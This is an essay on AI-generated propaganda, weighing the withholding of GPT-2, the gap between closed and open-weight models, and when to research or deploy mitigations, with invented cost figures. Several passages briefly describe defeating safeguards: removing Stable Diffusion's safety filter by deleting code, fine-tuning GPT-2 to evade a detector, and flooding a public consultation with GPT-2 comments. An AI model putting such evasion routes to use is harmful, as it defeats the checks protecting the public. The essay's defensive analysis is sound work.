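In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated how much protection OpenAI had gained. He started from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he calculated that training it in a month would take about 80 processors, or ten rented servers at around $5,300 each. He doubled the total of about $50,000 to allow for mistakes, which gave $100,000. He estimated that someone willing to spend ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for about $20,000.

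A government trying to swing an election can easily afford $100,000, but a student or a small charity can't. Howard expected OpenAI's decision to withhold the model to give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But he thought the best defence against machine-written propaganda was to use the same tools to identify and answer it, and the decision left fewer people able to do that. He didn't know whether bringing misuse forward by releasing the model was worse than weakening the defence by withholding it.

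Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and Nvidia, said in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019) that OpenAI's closed approach had "put academics at a big disadvantage". VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that the organisation wasn't highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm. Lawfare later wrote that OpenAI had reduced the disadvantage to smaller institutions by sharing information with trusted partners.

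Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, who built the fake-news model Grover, took Howard's point about defence further by arguing for release. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reported that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. They still limited the largest version to researchers at first, then released it fully some months later, once other large models were public and they saw little harm in doing so. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) proposed that in future, reviewers could study the code of a smaller version and vote on whether to publish the full model.

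OpenAI's success in building a detector from samples of text weakened this argument. Researching a defence early doesn't require releasing the model early.

A developer that can't tell what others are building can't know whether withholding a model will delay them by a week or a year. Two researchers at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The two did this partly to show that it was feasible, according to Solaiman and colleagues. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because it had already described the model and motivated people could copy it. Before the announcement, OpenAI had been unsure whether other laboratories were close to building something similar, and afterwards it could learn little about most attempts to copy GPT-2.

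The delay probably prevented little propaganda, since GPT-2 was too unreliable for most propagandists. The better defence of OpenAI's decision is that it gave researchers practice. Zelikman thought they should work out their rules on a case with modest stakes instead of waiting for a dangerous one. There is some evidence that this happened. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also copied GPT-2, planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face withheld some of its models, and Salesforce released its own model with an analysis of the social effects of such models.

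### How long a leader stays ahead

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, without naming who said what. Some participants thought developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. Participants widely agreed that the leading developers should use their position to set norms. The short window made this urgent, because a few companies can agree on rules more easily than many can.

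The participants disagreed about whether disinformation was a serious risk. One pointed out that photography and Photoshop had raised the same fears and had made the public more wary. This participant added that paying people might still be cheaper than using a model. Others thought a model would be much cheaper than training and paying writers. They agreed that somebody should study the costs, and Musser's estimates appeared in 2023, more than two years later. Another participant suggested laws requiring people to disclose AI-written text. The EU's disclosure duties began in August 2026, nearly six years after the discussion.

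So even the study of costs took longer than the nine months developers supposedly had. The obvious objection to the argument about norms is that the window closes too soon for anyone to agree on them. Companies outside the original group also have no reason to follow them. The automated Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns of 2026 used downloadable Chinese models, whose developers weren't involved in OpenAI's attempts to write shared norms with its rivals.

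Leaders may also choose norms that suit themselves. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the board. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before the company Stability or someone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and to make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email implies that nobody had yet released such a model, more than two years after GPT-3 appeared, so the estimate of six to nine months was too pessimistic for that kind of release.

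The gap between open-weight and closed models is now much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

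Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. None of these sources measures the lag for running an influence campaign. The lag may hardly matter for writing persuasive messages, because small open-weight models could already do that in 2024.

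Suppose a company starts a two-year research project on the day its own hosted model crosses a threshold. It can monitor its customers at once, so the danger comes mostly from open-weight models. If those models catch up in three months, the defence will be 21 months late, and if they take ten months, it will be 14 months late. Testing the hosted model privately for six months before release would give the company six more months of warning, but the defence would still be 15 or 8 months late.

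Nobody can recall released weights, which is a strong reason for developers to be cautious before releasing them but a weaker reason for any one developer to withhold them permanently. If Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, had kept its model private, Amazon's model would have reached the same level about 84 days later if the current gap between them stayed the same, and another Chinese company might have done so sooner. Research on a defence that works against every developer's models remains useful when other developers catch up.

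### A worked example of the timing

Suppose a defence takes two years to research, and the threshold is equally likely to arrive in one, three or five years. If researchers wait for the threshold, people go without the defence for two years in every case. If they start now, the defence is a year late if the threshold arrives in one year and ready in time otherwise, an average delay of four months. Starting now therefore shortens the average delay by 20 months.

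The saving is worth something only if the work is still useful when the threshold arrives. The value of starting now instead of waiting for the threshold is

(5/3) × H × q − C − Z

where H is the harm the defence would prevent each year, q is the chance that early work stays useful, C is the extra cost of starting early, and Z is any harm the early work causes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that H is $30 million, q is 50% and the whole research project costs $6 million. Researchers will need to do the work eventually, so the extra cost of starting now comes mainly from the chance of having to do it twice, and is half of $6 million, or $3 million. If the research does no harm, starting now is worth $25 million minus $3 million, or $22 million.

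The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, before starting now stopped being worthwhile.

| Assumption | In the example | Starting now loses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm the defence prevents | $30 million | Below $3.6 million |
| Chance that early work stays useful | 50% | Below about 11% |
| Chance that the threshold ever arrives | 100% | Below about 21% |
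| Harm caused by the early work | Nothing | Above $22 million |

Early research would still be worth funding even if these figures contained large errors, because the project costs little compared with the harm. If the project cost $60 million instead of $6 million, it would lose $5 million even with the original figures.

Faster research weakens the case for starting early but doesn't remove it. If AI cuts the project from two years to one, waiting leaves one unprotected year and starting now leaves none, so the benefit of starting now, before costs, falls from $25 million to $15 million. Noticing the threshold late strengthens the case. If nobody notices for a year, waiting leaves three unprotected years, and the benefit rises from $25 million to $40 million.

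But the comparison overstates the case for starting research today, because it leaves out the options between starting now and waiting for the threshold, such as starting next year.

| Research starts | Threshold in 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years | Average unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 year | 0 | 0 | 4 months |
| In one year | 2 years | 0 | 0 | 8 months |
| In two years, or at the threshold if sooner | 2 years | 1 year | 0 | 12 months |
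| At the threshold | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 24 months |

Delaying the start by one year reduces protection by only four months on average. Waiting is better if researchers learn enough in that year to raise the chance of useful work from 50% to more than about 61%. Such learning reverses the answer much more easily than anything in the first table.

Whether researchers would learn that much in a year depends on the defence. Someone building a detector for the quirks of a particular model will learn a lot by waiting for it. In 2019, the accuracy of one OpenAI detector fell to 76% when researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, a change that any propagandist could make. Watermark designers would have learned much less by waiting, because the same method works on models two years apart. Agreements with platforms also depend little on the next model, and they take the longest to arrange.

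### Objections that the figures can hide

The threat may be overestimated. In 2019, Zhang noticed that GPT-2's best-known sample described unicorns with a single horn and then gave them four, and concluded that a malicious user couldn't use any of OpenAI's samples directly. That was a fair assessment of GPT-2, and known disinformation operations since then have mostly reached few people. Nobody has a reliable dollar figure for the harm they do, so H could be far below $30 million. But if the threat does turn out to be small, mitigation research will only have wasted its budget, while restrictions would also have made the model less useful to every user. Researchers can limit the waste by working on defences that apply to several threats, such as account monitoring, which also catches fraud.

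Early work can also take attention from present harms. Participants at the 2020 workshop discussed both the racial, gender and religious biases GPT-3 already had and the disinformation it might one day produce. Some of the remedies they listed for bias, such as filtering the model's output and having outsiders try to make it produce harmful text, can also help against misuse, so researchers working on these don't have to choose between present and future harms.

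If a project takes researchers away from other work, its true cost includes the value of that work. Suppose the same people could instead finish an anti-fraud tool two years sooner, and the tool would prevent $15 million of losses a year. Working on propaganda first would then allow $30 million in fraud, more than the $22 million it gains. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this may be a better objection to early research than the risk of obsolescence, though it is hard to see in a budget that lists only salaries.

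Publicity can teach people how to misuse language models or inspire them to try. Howard observed that in technology the hard part is usually showing that something is possible. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 made people take machine-written propaganda seriously, and it presumably gave some propagandists the idea too. On the forums that OpenAI watched, though, the people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. Defensive research can also help misusers directly. When Solaiman and colleagues published their detector's code, they acknowledged that adversaries could use the code to evade the detector.

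In the example, each extra month of misuse without a defence costs $2.5 million. Publicity would have to bring misuse forward by about nine months to cancel the $22 million gain. That seems unlikely for a paper on watermarking but more plausible for a working kit that runs fake accounts.

Researchers can reduce the danger by telling the people who can fix a weakness before they tell everyone else, as security researchers do with software flaws. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a student who used GPT-2 in 2019 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on healthcare in Idaho. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed that GPT-2 had written them. Partly as a result, the US government's main website for public comments added tests to check that users are human. This approach works less well when the weakness is in how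 people respond to an argument, because a software patch can't fix that.

### Where early restriction fails

Anderljung and Hazell judge restrictions by the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio divides how much a measure reduces misuse by how much it reduces legitimate use. (One sentence in their paper inverts this second ratio, but their formula puts misuse on top.) If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it causes.

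Suppose one request in a thousand to a language model is for propaganda, each such request does $5 of harm, and each legitimate request is worth 10 cents. The value ratio is about 0.001 × 50, or 0.05, so to do at least as much good as harm, a measure must stop a share of misuse at least 20 times as large as the share of legitimate use it disrupts. Withholding the model stops all of both, so its targetedness ratio is 1. The product of the two ratios is 0.05, so withholding does 20 times as much harm as good. Account monitoring that stops 40% of misuse and disrupts 0.5% of legitimate use has a targetedness ratio of 80 and a product of 4, so it does four times as much good as harm.

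Open-weight models also reduce the benefit of monitoring. If three quarters of the propagandists whom the company stops switch to a downloadable model, monitoring prevents only 10% of misuse, and the product falls to 1. Monitoring is as accurate as before, but its benefit is now barely enough to justify the burden on honest users.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are easier to justify when other measures aren't enough, when the harm is large, and when a restriction barely affects legitimate use. Biological weapons fit the first two conditions fairly well, but influence operations have so far fit them badly. Even with a perfect model, a propagandist still needs accounts that look authentic, so platforms have another chance to intervene, for example by requiring identification or a small fee. These measures also have drawbacks, especially for people who need anonymity,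 but they don't stop others from using the model.

The timing example also shows why early restriction is harder to defend than early research. A company can usually restrict a hosted model within months. Suppose restriction takes three months and then prevents all $30 million of yearly harm. Waiting until the threshold to start would therefore allow $7.5 million of harm. If the restriction costs legitimate users $20 million a year, imposing it now would cost them $60 million on average before the threshold is reached. The same reasoning favors waiting to restrict but starting research early, because research takes longer and costs the public little.

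Whether to deploy a mitigation early depends partly on how much it would burden users. Google and Anthropic found no visible loss of quality from their text watermarks, so using one before it is needed burdens users little and gives platforms and investigators time to learn how to check for it. Requiring every social media user to show identification would be a much greater burden, so a government could reasonably prepare that rule without bringing it into force.

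Open weights are the main exception. A company can tighten access to a hosted model later, but it can't recall weights once they are released. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A short delay before releasing weights may therefore be worthwhile if no equally capable model is already available and somebody uses the time to prepare.

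Anderljung and Hazell propose that developers release generative models widely only once safeguards such as capable detection systems exist. Under that norm, starting research late prolongs the restrictions. A developer that began a two-year detection project only after finishing its model would have to delay the model's wide release by two years. By Raschka's estimate, someone else would release a downloadable equivalent after about three months.
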